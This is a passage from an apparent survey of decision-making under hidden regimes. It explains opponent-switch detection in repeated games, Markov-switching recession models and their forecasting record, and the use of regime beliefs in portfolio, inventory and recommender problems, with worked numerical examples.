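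For an exact model, the state must record everything the opponent's strategy uses. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so it requires the moves of the last two rounds, which makes 16 states. But a smaller model can score better, as Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2016) found in *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents*. Their opponent moved from tit-for-two-tats to tit-for-tat halfway through 500 rounds. At its best setting, their learner averaged 2.86 points per round with one round of history and 2.58 with two, because the larger model took longer to learn. (A lone defector scores 4 instead of 5 in these experiments.)

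### Hidden cards and hidden strategies

A poker player's cards are also hidden, but they are a hidden state under fixed rules. Suppose the opponent has a strong hand 20% of the time. A cautious opponent bets big with every strong hand and no others. A bluffer also bets big with half of all weak hands, and so bets big in 60% of hands. If the agent considers both styles equally likely and then sees a big bet, the probability that the opponent is a bluffer rises from 50% to 75%, and the probability of a strong hand rises from 20% to 50%.

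After the next deal, the probability of a strong hand returns to 20%, because the last hand gives no information about the new one. The belief about the opponent's style carries over, with a small adjustment for a possible switch.

Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, study games in which only the opponent's strategy is hidden, so an agent that could see it would face an ordinary MDP. In poker, by contrast, a player who knew the opponent's strategy exactly would still face a POMDP because the opponent's cards are hidden.

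### Relearning after a switch

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts the ways of handling a changing opponent into five groups. An agent can ignore the changes, forget old data, prepare replies to particular opponents, learn models of the opponent, or reason about what the opponent is thinking.

MDP-CL plays at random for a fixed number of rounds and learns an MDP from the results. It then follows the best policy for that MDP while it learns a second model from later rounds. At regular intervals it compares the two models, and if they differ by more than a threshold, it discards both and returns to random play.

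*Opponent Modeling against Non-stationary Strategies* (Hernandez-Leal, 2015) compared MDP-CL with an HM-MDP learner in the prisoner's dilemma. MDP-CL didn't need to be given the number of strategies in advance, and it computed its policy faster because it solves an MDP instead of a POMDP. However, it discards its model of each strategy after a switch. One later version therefore keeps its old models in case a strategy returns, and another starts with a list of models.

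*Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) describes DriftER, which uses a single model and monitors its prediction errors. The model predicts the next state in every round, and DriftER computes a 95% confidence interval for the rate of wrong predictions. It relearns the model once the upper end of this interval has risen n rounds in a row. The upper end normally rises after a wrong prediction and falls after a right one, so in practice DriftER relearns the model after n wrong predictions in a row.

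If the opponent deviates from its strategy by mistake with probability ε per round, the probability of mistakes in all of n given rounds is ε^n. Setting n to log δ / log ε makes this probability equal to δ. With ε = 0.1 and an alarm after n = 3 consecutive errors, a false alarm occurs about once every 1,110 rounds. If the opponent switches to a strategy that the old model predicts wrongly half the time, the alarm comes after 14 rounds on average. DriftER's published guarantee assumes that the run of errors has already occurred, so it limits false alarms but not this delay.

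Hernandez-Leal also tested DriftER in Power TAC, a simulated energy market in which competing brokers buy electricity wholesale and sell it to customers. Against opponents that switched strategy, DriftER made more profit than a former Power TAC champion, which adapted slowly to sudden changes.

The right settings for both methods depend on how often the opponent switches. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) presents a learner that restarts at varying rates and adapts to the number of switches without knowing it in advance. The learner also adapts to a measure of how much the opponent's policy varies overall. This measure can be misleading by itself because it can be very large even if the opponent switches only once.

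### Switches that leave no trace

An agent can't detect a switch by comparing models or counting prediction errors if the switch leaves the opponent's moves unchanged. Suppose the agent has learned to defect against Bully, and the opponent switches to tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat copies the agent's defections, so both players continue to defect and the agent scores 1 per round when it could score 3. Researchers call this shadowing. The agent can discover the switch only by changing its own play. DriftER therefore continues to try other actions after it has learned a good policy, a practice called drift exploration. MDP-CL doesn't, so it can miss such switches.

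The same problem can arise during mutual cooperation. Suppose a tit-for-tat opponent may have switched to unconditional cooperation. Both strategies make the same moves as long as the agent cooperates. The agent can tell them apart by defecting once and then cooperating while it observes the reply.

Against tit-for-tat, the agent scores 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. This costs 1 point, after which cooperation resumes. Against an unconditional cooperator, it scores 5 and then 3, and can then defect in every round for 5 points each. Over ten rounds it scores 48 instead of 30, a gain of 18. If q is the probability that the opponent now cooperates unconditionally, the test is worthwhile when

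18q > 1 − q

or when q exceeds 1/19, about 5%. This assumes that the opponent keeps its strategy for those ten rounds.

If the chance of such a switch is 1% per round, q passes 1/19 after six rounds of cooperation. Above that threshold, testing once is better than never testing, but waiting longer lets the agent cover more rounds with each test. The switch comes after 100 rounds on average, so an agent that tests every k rounds loses about 100/k points to testing before the switch. It then misses out on about k points between the switch and the next test. The total loss is lowest at k = 10.

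Hernandez-Leal and colleagues designed R-max# to find undetected switches without a list of strategies. It builds on R-max, a learning method that explores by assigning the highest possible reward to every state-action pair it hasn't tried often enough. R-max# assigns that reward again to any pair it hasn't updated for τ rounds, which leads it to retry the pair. Finding a switch this way takes longer than the single defection in the example, because R-max# has no candidate strategies to compare. With four states, two actions and two visits to each pair, it needs at least 16 rounds to relearn every pair.

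The table gives average points per round in 1,000-round games against an opponent that switched at random among tit-for-tat, Pavlov and Bully. Each of the last two columns is for a different probability that the opponent drew a new strategy in a given round.

| Method | Drift exploration? | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply at all times | Not needed | 2.32 | 2.33 |
| R-max# combined with MDP-CL | Yes | 2.05 | 2.09 |
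| MDP-CL with added exploration | Yes | 1.94 | 2.05 |
| MDP-CL | No | 1.70 | 1.84 |
| R-max# | Yes | 1.69 | 1.73 |

With a 1% chance of a new draw, adding exploration to MDP-CL closed about 40% of its gap to perfect play. But R-max# alone did worse than MDP-CL without exploration, because it spends too much time rechecking and too little using what it has learned. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues chose the best settings for each method, which an agent facing an unfamiliar opponent couldn't do.

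The choice of τ mattered a lot in a second experiment, where the agent was a buyer negotiating with a seller. At first the seller insisted on a price of 8. After 100 negotiations, it began accepting 6 from buyers who waited until the third round of offers. A buyer who immediately offers 8 never discovers this. With τ = 100, R-max# earned 2.16 per negotiation, compared with 1.79 for R-max, which doesn't recheck. With τ = 20, R-max# earned only 1.10 because it was constantly exploring.

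Rechecking is wasted if the best reply stays the same after a switch. In one prisoner's dilemma test, the opponent mixed tit-for-tat and Pavlov and changed the proportions halfway through. R-max averaged 2.91 points, while R-max# averaged between 2.37 and 2.75, depending on τ.

### Tracking a list of strategies

BPR+ extends Bayesian policy reuse to opponents that switch strategies. The agent has a list of strategies the opponent might use and a reply to each. For every combination of reply and strategy, it stores the probabilities of different rewards. After each round, it updates its belief about the opponent's strategy from the reward it received, as a filter would. BPR+ adds a small constant to the belief in each strategy so that none reaches zero. The constant replaces the switching probabilities of an exact filter, but it treats all strategies alike, so BPR+ can't learn that one strategy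 tends to follow another.

BPR+ can also add strategies to its list. If recent rewards have been improbable under every known strategy, it explores, learns an MDP that models the new strategy, and computes a reply. It then simulates the new reply against the old strategies, and the old replies against the new strategy, to complete its table of reward probabilities. Learning a new strategy this way requires the opponent to keep using it until the agent has learned it.

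In *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Rosman and colleagues, 2016), BPR+ took about four rounds to find the best reply to a strategy on its list and about 60 to learn a new one. Against an opponent that switched every 200 rounds among strategies on the list, BPR+ averaged 2.24 points, the version of MDP-CL that starts with the same list averaged 2.18, and a player who always knew the opponent's strategy averaged 2.53. When BPR+ started with an empty list, it averaged 2.17 and the informed player 2.32. BPR+ therefore scored 89% of the informed player's average with the list and 94% without it, but the opponents in the two tests evidently used different mixes of strategies, so comparing the tests doesn't show how much the list helped.

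Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, track strategies by the opponent's moves instead of the agent's rewards. Their method, OPS-DeMo, keeps a running error for each policy on a list. After each move, it adds one minus the probability that the policy gave to that move, and then subtracts a decay

d = α e_f + (1 − α) e_n

Here e_f is the average error if the opponent follows the policy, e_n is the average error if it moves at random, and α sets how strict the test is. The running error can't fall below zero. When the error of the assumed policy reaches a threshold, the agent switches to the policy with the lowest error.

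Suppose a policy chooses one of five moves with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.05. Then e_f is 0.35 and e_n is 0.8, so with α = 0.9 the decay is 0.395. On average, the running error falls by 0.045 per move if the opponent follows the policy and rises by 0.405 if it moves at random. With α = 0.99, the error rises slightly faster, by 0.446 per move, but falls by only 0.0045, so chance errors take much longer to fade. The method fails if the assumed policy chooses uniformly among the five moves, because every move then adds 0.8 and the decay subtracts 0.8, leaving the running error unchanged whatever the opponent does.

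Mridul and colleagues tested OPS-DeMo on a 10 × 10 grid, where two predators had to catch two prey. The "opponent" was the other predator, a partner that changed its target every 100 steps. OPS-DeMo averaged a reward of 90.0 per episode, compared with 60.1 for an agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The PPO agent had no estimate of its partner's target, so the test shows that tracking the partner helps but doesn't compare ways of tracking. OPS-DeMo already has the probability of every move under every policy on its list, and an exact filter would need no other evidence.

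### Opponents who reason about the agent

The methods so far treat switches as random, but an opponent can also choose its strategy by predicting what the agent will do. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018) designed Bayes-ToMoP for such opponents in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others.

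The agent keeps one belief about the opponent's strategy, as in BPR+, and a second about what the opponent expects the agent to do. It uses the second belief to predict the opponent's best choice, then combines this prediction with the first belief. If its confidence in such predictions is c, it multiplies all probabilities in the first belief by 1 − c and adds c to the probability of the predicted strategy. For example, suppose the first belief gives three strategies probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the agent predicts the first strategy, and c is 0.3. The combined probabilities are 0.44, 0.35 and 0.21, so the agent now considers the first strategy the most likely. It raises c when its win rate improves and stops using the predictions when its win rate falls too low.

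Yang and colleagues tested the method in a simple soccer game on a 7 × 7 grid. The table gives win rates against an opponent that uses Bayesian policy reuse to predict the agent's policy, one that switches at random, and one that alternates between the two. Deep BPR+ is a version of BPR+ that uses neural networks and takes the opponent's past behavior into account.

| Method | Predicts the agent | Switches at random | Alternates |
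|---|---|---|---|
| BPR+ | 49.8% | 99.4% | 66.3% |
| Deep BPR+ | 71.6% | 99.5% | 78.9% |
| Bayes-ToMoP | 99.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% |

BPR+ won only half its games against the first opponent because both players reasoned the same way. Bayes-ToMoP did slightly worse than BPR+ against random switching, since it first had to detect that the opponent wasn't making predictions. Its 99.8% win rate depends on reasoning exactly one step further than the opponent, and when two Bayes-ToMoP players met, neither had an advantage. In these tests, Bayes-ToMoP had a complete list of the opponent's possible policies.

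### When the agent's play causes the switch

A more general objection to hidden-mode models of games is that real opponents react to what the player does. An HM-MDP assumes that actions don't influence the mode, which is reasonable for the weather, but an opponent has good reason to change a losing strategy.

A mode's transition probabilities can include an opponent's simple reactions to the agent. Tit-for-tat, for example, reacts in every round, but it follows a fixed rule that depends on the last round. The difficulty arises when the agent's play affects which strategy the opponent uses next.

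In the prisoner's dilemma, this can greatly increase the number of points an agent loses by testing its opponent. Suppose the opponent may be a grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. In HM-MDP terms, the agent's defection switches the opponent from a cooperative mode to a hostile one. If the agent tests a grim trigger once, the agent scores 5, then 0, then 1 in each of the next eight rounds, for a total of 13 instead of 30. The agent therefore loses 17 points by testing, instead of 1. If the only other possible opponent is an unconditional cooperator, the test is worthwhile only when the probability of facing the cooperator is above 17/35, or about 49%, instead of 5%.

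An opponent can also learn from the agent's tests. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) gives the example of the poker program Libratus, which computed new responses between sessions of a 120,000-hand match to the bet sizes its opponents had used most. A player can find out whether a strategy works against such an opponent only by using it, but using it gives the opponent a chance to fix the weakness that the strategy exploits, so past wins may overstate the chance of winning the next game. The paper therefore studies when a player should stop practicing and choose a strategy, or decline to play.

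One approach is to model how the opponent reacts to the learner. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) assumes that the opponent's policy is a fixed function of the learner's last m policies. Once the learner has used the same policy for m episodes, the opponent's response stops changing, so the learner can measure how good that policy is in the long run.

This also changes how to measure regret. Suppose an agent defects in all 100 rounds against tit-for-tat and scores 5 + 99 = 104. Ordinary regret compares this score with that of the best fixed choice against the moves the opponent actually made. Defecting was the best choice against those moves, so the regret is zero. Policy regret also accounts for how the opponent would have responded to different choices. An agent that always cooperated would have scored 300, so the policy regret is 196.

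The assumption that the opponent's response is fixed is weaker than the HM-MDP's assumption that the opponent doesn't respond at all. But it still excludes an opponent that remembers everything, such as one playing grim trigger, or one that keeps improving, as Libratus did.

### Steering the opponent

Another approach is to use this influence to keep the opponent's strategy stable. Wang and colleagues give the example of a volleyball player whose teammate can't decide who should take balls that land between them. The player can step back every time so that the teammate learns to take the ball, and then doesn't have to learn to predict the teammate.

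In their model, the opponent keeps one strategy during an interaction, and its next strategy depends on what happened in that interaction. A neural network learns to predict the next strategy from the record of the last interaction, much as LILAC predicts the next episode's conditions, except that the agent's behavior can now affect them. The agent maximizes

(1 − β) × task reward + β × stability reward

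where the stability reward is lower the more the predicted strategy changes from one interaction to the next. If the strategy stops changing, the agent only has to learn a reply to one strategy, in what is effectively an ordinary MDP.

Wang and colleagues tested the method in seven simulated tasks. In one group of tasks, the agent tried to get close to an opponent at an unknown point on a circle. The opponent moved to another point for the next interaction if the agent finished inside the circle and otherwise stayed, so the agent learned to finish outside. In a driving task, it was the only learner to avoid all collisions. It did so by always passing early on the left, after which the other car moved to the right. In most tasks, the agent did about as well as one that could see the opponent's strategy, and better than a similar method without the stability reward.

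In every task, however, the opponent followed a simple programmed rule, and the agent had some way to make it settle on a strategy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is not always possible, and that the stable strategy should be at least as good for the agent as the alternatives. For example, always defecting keeps tit-for-tat stable but earns the agent 1 point per round instead of 3. In games like poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a predictable opponent is easy to exploit, so a capable opponent will resist being made predictable.

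## Forecasting: economic regimes and the decisions that rest on them

Economists usually call a hidden mode a regime. It is often reasonable to assume that regimes change independently of the forecaster, because a recession, unlike an opponent's change of strategy in a game, isn't an attempt to exploit anyone. But data on regime changes are scarce. The US economy had only seven recessions between 1952 and 1984, whereas Li and Stoltz's simulated bank went through thousands of regime changes.

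### Recessions as a hidden regime

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, modeled the quarterly growth of US output as

y_t = m(s_t) + u_t

Here y_t is the percentage growth of real gross national product (GNP), s_t is the regime, and m(s_t) is the average growth in that regime. The noise u_t depends partly on its own values in the previous four quarters. The regime s_t follows a two-state Markov chain, and the forecaster sees only y_t. The model has no actions, so it is an extended hidden Markov model rather than an HM-MDP. Chiappa classifies it as a switching autoregressive model, in which observations depend on earlier observations as well as on the regime.

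Hamilton estimated the model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded growth rates most probable. The filter does most of the work, as Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, explains. Before each quarter, the filter's belief implies a probability density f for the coming growth rate. The sum

L = Σ log f(y_t | earlier growth rates)

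measures how well a set of parameters predicts the whole record, and a computer adjusts the parameters until L stops rising.

Boldin (1996), in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton’s Markov Switching Model Approach*, lists the original estimates for Hamilton’s model. Output grows by 1.16% per quarter on average in one regime and shrinks by 0.36% in the other, so the regimes look like expansions and recessions. An expansion continues into the next quarter with probability 0.905 and a recession with probability 0.755. Expansions therefore last an average of 1/(1 − 0.905), or about 10.5 quarters, and recessions an average of 1/(1 − 0.755), or about 4.1 quarters.

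The noise has a standard deviation of 0.77, about half the distance between the two average growth rates, so a single quarter's figure is rarely enough to tell which regime the economy is in. Suppose a forecaster gives the coming quarter a 90% chance of expansion. If we ignore the noise's dependence on its past values, zero growth lowers this probability to 76%, and a fall of 0.5% lowers it to 47%.

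### Why forecasts return to the average

If b₀ is the probability that the economy is in expansion now, the probability k quarters ahead is

b_k = 0.72 + 0.66^k (b₀ − 0.72)

With the 1989 estimates, the economy spends 72% of its time in expansion in the long run. In his 2016 survey, Hamilton writes the growth forecast in the same form, as the long-run average plus a gap that shrinks by a constant factor each quarter. That factor is the sum of the two persistence probabilities minus one. It equals 0.66 with the 1989 estimates, so about a third of the gap disappears every quarter. The table ignores the noise's dependence on its own past values.

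| Quarters ahead | Chance of expansion, if now in recession | Expected growth, if now in recession | Expected growth, if now in expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.02% | 1.02% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.26% | 0.92% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.53% | 0.82% |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.70% | 0.75% |
| Long run | 0.72 | 0.74% | 0.74% |

The forecasts converge because the economy may switch regimes in any quarter, so the current regime gives less and less information about later ones. A forecaster who knows the economy is in recession today makes almost the same forecast for two years ahead as one who knows it is in expansion.

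Growth returns to its average after a recession, but the lost output is not recovered. If the economy is in recession this quarter rather than expansion, expected growth is lower by 1.00 point next quarter, 0.66 points the quarter after, 0.44 the quarter after that, and so on, for a total of 2.95 points. This agrees with Hamilton's 1989 finding that a typical recession is associated with a permanent 3% drop in the level of GNP.

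All these forecasts assume that a regime's age doesn't affect its chance of ending. *A Markov Switching Model of GNP Growth With Duration Dependence* (1997) dropped that assumption and found that expansions become less likely to end as they age, while contractions become more likely to. A recession that has already lasted a year would then be more likely to end soon than the table implies.

### How solid the two regimes are

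Boldin re-estimated Hamilton's 1989 model on revised data and got similar estimates only with the same years and a particular starting guess. Two other solutions made the data more than eight times as probable. In both, the low-growth regime is a drop in output of 1.6% or 2.1% that usually ends after one quarter, which doesn't fit the usual meaning of a recession. When Boldin extended the data by two years, to 1986, the solution that resembled Hamilton's disappeared. A model with three regimes (recession, normal expansion and rapid growth) was more stable, especially if each regime had to last more than one quarter.

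A simpler version, in which the noise doesn't depend on its past, has held up better. Hamilton's 2016 survey compares this version's estimates with the dates that a National Bureau of Economic Research committee sets for the start and end of US recessions. By the bureau's dates, output grows at an average annual rate of 4.5% in expansions, and an expansion continues into the next quarter 95% of the time. Maximum likelihood gives very similar values without using those dates.

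The simpler model has also done well in real time. Since 2005, the website Econbrowser has published the model's recession probabilities every quarter without later revision, and Hamilton reports that they track the bureau's dates very well. Each probability is for the previous quarter, so the model has one extra quarter of data. This record shows that the model identifies recessions soon after they begin, but forecasting growth also requires knowing when the next switch will come.

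### Accuracy on new data

Switching models usually describe past data better than linear models, which predict growth as a fixed weighted sum of its recent values, but they often do no better on data the forecaster didn't use for estimation. Dacco and Satchell tried to explain this in *Why do regime-switching models forecast so badly?* (1999). They analyzed a simple switching model of exchange rates and found that even a forecaster who knows the true model can do worse than one who predicts no change. A slight increase in how often the forecaster misjudges the future regime is enough to remove the model's whole advantage.

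Suppose an exchange rate drifts up by 1% per quarter in one regime and down by 1% in the other, and the regimes are equally common. Random noise adds the same amount to every forecaster's error, so we can leave it out. A forecast of no change then has a squared error of 1 every quarter. A forecaster who names a regime has a squared error of 0 when right and 4 when wrong, and so does better only if wrong less than a quarter of the time. If the persistence is 0.9 and the forecaster knows the current regime, naming the same regime will be wrong 10% of the time one quarter ahead but 30% of the time four quarters ahead.

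A forecaster who averages over the belief avoids this loss. With a 30% chance of the other regime, the average forecast is 0.4% instead of 1%, and the mean squared error is 0.84. But the probabilities have to be about right. If the forecaster thinks the chance of the other regime is 10% when it is really 30%, the forecast is 0.8% and the mean squared error is exactly 1, so the advantage is gone again.

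The possible gain is modest even if the forecaster never mistakes the current regime. With the 1989 estimates for GNP, such a forecaster would have a mean squared error about 19% lower than one who always predicted average growth when forecasting the next quarter, and 2% lower when forecasting four quarters ahead. A linear model captures part of this gain because it also accounts for the tendency of low growth to follow low growth.

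Bessec and Bouabdallah (2005), in *What Causes the Forecasting Failure of Markov-Switching Models?*, tested this on simulated data, where they knew a switching model was correct. They chose parameters close to the GNP estimates and repeated each simulation 2,000 times. One quarter ahead, the switching model's mean absolute error was at most 12% lower than the linear model's, and the difference had almost disappeared by eight quarters ahead.

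They then divided the switching model's error into four parts. On average, about 60% came from not knowing the future regimes, 10–15% from errors in the estimated parameters, and most of the rest from ordinary noise. Uncertainty about the current and past regimes contributed almost nothing, so a better filter would hardly have helped. However, the simulated regimes were further apart, relative to the noise, than those in the GNP estimates, so uncertainty about the current regime probably matters more for real data.

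Bessec and Bouabdallah conclude that better forecasts require better predictions of the regime. One way to improve those predictions is to let the switching probabilities depend on other data. The *User's Guide* for the statistics program EViews re-estimates a 1994 model by Filardo that uses an index of leading indicators in this way. When the index rises, an expansion in industrial production becomes less likely to end and a contraction more likely. The example shows that the index is related to switches in past data, but it doesn't test forecasts.

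The results for actual GNP depend heavily on the period. Boot and Pick (2014), in *Optimal forecasts from Markov switching models*, forecast 124 quarters, using only earlier quarters to choose and estimate the model each time. They also tried a new way of weighting past data. The standard method estimates growth in a regime mainly from quarters that probably belonged to it. Their new method also gives some weight to other quarters, which adds bias but reduces noise, and it accounts for uncertainty about which regime each quarter belonged to. The table shows how mean squared error differed from that of the best linear model.

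| Period | Standard switching forecast | Forecast allowing for uncertain regimes |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–1993 | −15% | −24% |
| 1993–2003 | +9% | +8% |
| 2003–2014 | +2% | −1% |
| Whole period | 0% | −4% |

The new weights were significantly better than the standard ones over the whole period, but 1983–1993 was the only subperiod with statistically significant gains. A version that treated the estimated regimes as certain brought no improvement, so the gain came from allowing for uncertainty about the regimes.

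*Forecasting with Markov switching models* (2015), a summary of this work, attributes the models' poor reputation largely to the choice of test period. Many tests used the "great moderation", a long stretch of steady growth that began in the 1980s. Suppose there are three regimes, with slumps and booms equally far below and above normal growth. The best forecast in the normal regime is then the average of all past quarters, because the slumps and booms cancel out. A linear model will therefore forecast best in any test that consists mostly of normal quarters.

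This can't be the whole explanation, since the standard switching forecast was also slightly worse than the linear one in 2003–2014, which included the deep recession of 2008–2009. *Forecasting Markov switching vector autoregressions* (Cavicchioli, 2024) still said that linear models usually forecast better on new data. Switching models have done better at forecasting interest rates and exchange-rate volatility.

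### Investing under hidden regimes

Dacco and Satchell also concluded from their result that mean squared error is a poor way to judge nonlinear models. A decision may depend on the risk of a bad regime even when that risk hardly changes the average forecast. Guidolin and Chincoli (2017), in *Linear and Nonlinear Predictability in Investment Style Factors*, found some support for this conclusion. They forecast the returns of five stock portfolios, including one for the whole market and others that favored cheap stocks or recent winners. Complex models, including switching ones, were not uniformly more accurate than assuming a constant average return, but simple portfolio strategies based on switching forecasts were still profitable.

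Suppose that stocks earn 1% a month more than cash on average in a good regime and 1% less in a bad one, with standard deviations of 5% and 8%. An investor wants high returns but dislikes variance, and values a portfolio at its expected return minus A/2 times its variance. The best share of wealth to hold in stocks is

share = expected extra return / (A × variance of stock returns)

where both quantities are calculated from the investor's belief about the coming month. With A = 4, an investor who is certain of the good regime puts everything into stocks. At a 90% chance of the good regime the best share is 68%, at 70% it is 27%, and at 50% or below it is zero if the investor can't bet against stocks.

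An investor who acts on the most likely regime instead holds 100% in stocks whenever the chance of the good regime is above one half. At a 70% chance, this investor would be better off holding only cash, because the all-stock position is equivalent to a certain loss of 0.35% a month relative to cash. Holding 27% in stocks is equivalent to a certain gain of 0.05% a month.

Even an investor who uses the belief reacts late. *Improving Portfolio Performance Using a Novel Method for Predicting Financial Regimes* (2023) points out that any strategy based on detecting regimes will lose money after a switch, because it still holds the position that suited the old regime. Trading costs add to this loss.

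For example, suppose stocks lose 1% a month in a bad regime and gain 1% a month in a good one, and each trade costs 0.5% of the amount traded. An investor sells all stocks two months after a bad regime begins and buys them back two months after it ends. If the bad regime lasts D months, the investor avoids D − 2 months of losses, misses two months of gains, and pays 1% for the two trades. The net gain over never selling is about D − 5 percent, so the strategy beats never selling only if the bad regime lasts more than five months. Acting faster would shorten the delays but cause more false alarms, each of which also costs 1% in trades.

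### Stocking goods when demand has hidden regimes

A shop that orders too little loses sales or keeps customers waiting, and one that orders too much pays for storage. Treharne and Sox (2002), in *Adaptive Inventory Control for Nonstationary Demand and Partial Information*, studied this problem when demand depends on a hidden Markov chain. They compared certainty-equivalent control, which managers often use and which plans as if an estimate were certain, with other practical policies, such as looking only a few periods ahead. The other policies almost always performed much better.

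In Malladi, Erera and White (2018), in *Inventory Control with Modulated Demand and a Partially Observed Modulation Process*, the shop sees its stock and the demand in each period, and may also see other evidence about the regime, such as economic indicators. It chooses a stock level y before it learns the demand d, and then pays

p × max(d − y, 0) + h × max(y − d, 0)

where p is the penalty per missing unit and h is the storage cost per unsold unit. Customers whose orders the shop can't fill wait until the next delivery.

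Suppose p is 9 and h is 1. Customers want 10, 20 or 30 units in a slow week and 40, 50 or 60 in a busy week, and each amount is equally likely within its type of week. The shop minimizes its expected cost for the week by choosing the smallest stock that covers demand with a probability of at least p/(p + h), or 90%.

| Chance of a busy week | Best stock |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 30 |
| 10–15% | 40 |
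| 15–30% | 50 |
| Above 30% | 60 |

Malladi and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The best stock level stays constant within regions of the belief space, and a finite set of linear inequalities describes the regions. A manager can therefore look up the right level for any belief without solving a new problem.

In this example, the shop can tell last week's regime from last week's demand, but it doesn't know the coming week's. Suppose last week was slow, and a busy week follows a slow one 20% of the time. A shop that plans only for the most likely regime stocks 30 units, at an expected cost of 44. A shop that uses its full belief, the probability of each regime, stocks 50 units, at an expected cost of 30.7. If the chance of a busy week is 40%, the expected costs are 78 and 28. Below 10% and above 50%, both shops stock the same amount.

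Acting on the belief is most useful when the regime is uncertain and one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, as in the shop, or when intermediate actions are available, as in the portfolio. If there are only two actions and both mistakes are equally bad, the best action is always the one that suits the most likely regime.

The belief also has to be accurate. If the shop thinks the chance of a busy week is 20% when it is really 5%, it stocks 50 units and has a true expected cost of 30.2. A shop that acts on the most likely regime stocks 30 units and has an expected cost of 18.5.

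Minimizing each week's cost separately isn't always optimal. Suppose a slow week is followed by another slow week 95% of the time. After a busy week the shop stocks 60 units, but if the next week is slow, it may sell only 10 and have 50 left, although the table recommends 30. Malladi and colleagues prove that a shop can safely plan one period at a time if its leftover stock never exceeds the next target. Otherwise, while demand is still high, it has to consider that it may be left with too much stock later.

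A fixed charge for each order has a similar effect to trading costs. Under the same condition on leftover stock, the best policy is then to wait until stock falls to a lower level and order up to a higher one. Both levels depend on the belief.

These results assume that the shop always learns the full demand. *Inventory management with partially observed nonstationary demand* (2010) assumes that the shop learns the full demand only when it has enough stock to meet it. The shop can then probe demand by holding extra stock, as in the shop problem of Banerjee and colleagues.

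### Trades that move the market

The orders a shop places rarely affect whether its customers are willing to spend, but a large investor's trades can affect the economic regime. A model that leaves out this effect may lead to the wrong action.

Suppose a fund holds $100 million in stocks, and a switch to a crisis regime would reduce their value by 20%. The chance of a switch next month is 2%, so the expected loss is $0.4 million. In an HM-MDP, selling half the stocks doesn't affect this chance, so it should halve the expected loss to $0.2 million. But suppose the sale alarms other investors and raises the chance of a crisis to 10%. The expected loss on the remaining $50 million is then $1 million, 2.5 times the expected loss without the sale.

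A fund can also mistake the effect of its own trades for a change of regime. In the earlier portfolio example, suppose the fund gives the good regime a probability of 0.90 and then sells so much that it causes half of a 10% fall in the market. A filter that treats the whole fall as outside evidence lowers the probability to 0.71, while the 5% the fund didn't cause would have lowered it only to 0.89. The fund would then calculate that its best share in stocks is 28% instead of 65%, so it would sell more and push prices down further. Many small investors could have the same effect if they used similar models and sold at the same time.

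The fund can correct for its effect on prices if it can estimate how much of a fall its own trades caused. To account for its effect on the regime, it needs a model in which the switching probabilities depend on its actions, as Choi and colleagues suggested. This model is hard to estimate because crises are rare and records of small trades don't show what a very large one would do. Hamilton's 2016 survey discusses tipping points, at which feedback within the economy becomes dominant, as one source of regime changes. Near such a point, a sale that would normally be harmless could start a crisis.

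## Recommendation: users whose interests change

A recommender system chooses which films, products or posts to show a user. The hidden mode is what the user wants at that moment, which may be a lasting taste, such as a liking for documentaries, or a passing intent, such as finding a present for a child. The mode may also be how much patience the user has left. The system observes only clicks, ratings and purchases, and users rarely say when their interests have changed.

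These responses reveal the mode slowly because users ignore most recommendations. Suppose a user in the mood for comedy clicks on 12% of recommended comedies, and a user in the mood for documentaries clicks on 4%. A click triples the odds that the user wants comedy, but an ignored recommendation lowers them by only 8%. If the user wants comedy, the odds take about 42 recommendations on average to rise tenfold, and the user's mood may change before then. In the earlier example with modes A and B, the same rise took about three steps.

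A recommender has far more data on its modes than an economist has on recessions. It can learn how each kind of user behaves from thousands of earlier users, and then only has to identify which kind it is dealing with now.

### A bookstore that planned ahead

Shani, Heckerman and Brafman (2005), in *An MDP-Based Recommender System*, objected that most recommenders only predict what a user will choose next. In their example, an electronics shop can suggest a video recorder, which the customer will buy with probability 0.6, or a video camera, which the customer will buy with probability 0.5. The camera may be the better suggestion even if the sale itself earns less, because people who buy cameras come back for accessories.

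The MDP's state is the last items the customer chose, up to three. An action is a recommendation, and the reward is the shop's net profit. Recommending an item raises the probability that the customer buys it. The system starts with an assumed size for this effect and re-estimates it from customers' responses.

Shani and colleagues tested the system on Mitos, an Israeli online bookstore with over 15,000 titles. The site randomly assigned about half its customers to the MDP and the other half to a model that only predicted their next purchase. Profit per visit, excluding the first book, was 28% higher with the MDP. A difference at least this large would arise by chance 8% of the time. When the store removed all recommendations for a week, profit per visit was 17% lower than in the following week, though the season or a special event could have contributed.

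The 28% probably overstates the benefit of planning. When Shani and colleagues simulated customers with the model they had learned, the optimal policy earned 118.5 shekels per visit and recommending the most likely purchases earned 117.0, a difference of 1.3%. Customers put only about two books in their baskets on average, so there were few later purchases to plan for.

The system has no explicit hidden mode. Shani and colleagues describe it as an approximation to a POMDP that replaces the full history with a short window, and they consider a POMDP a more appropriate model of a user. For example, if a keen gardener buys three picture books for a grandchild, the window no longer contains any gardening books, but a belief over modes could still give some probability to a return to gardening.

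### Inferring the mode with a model learned in advance

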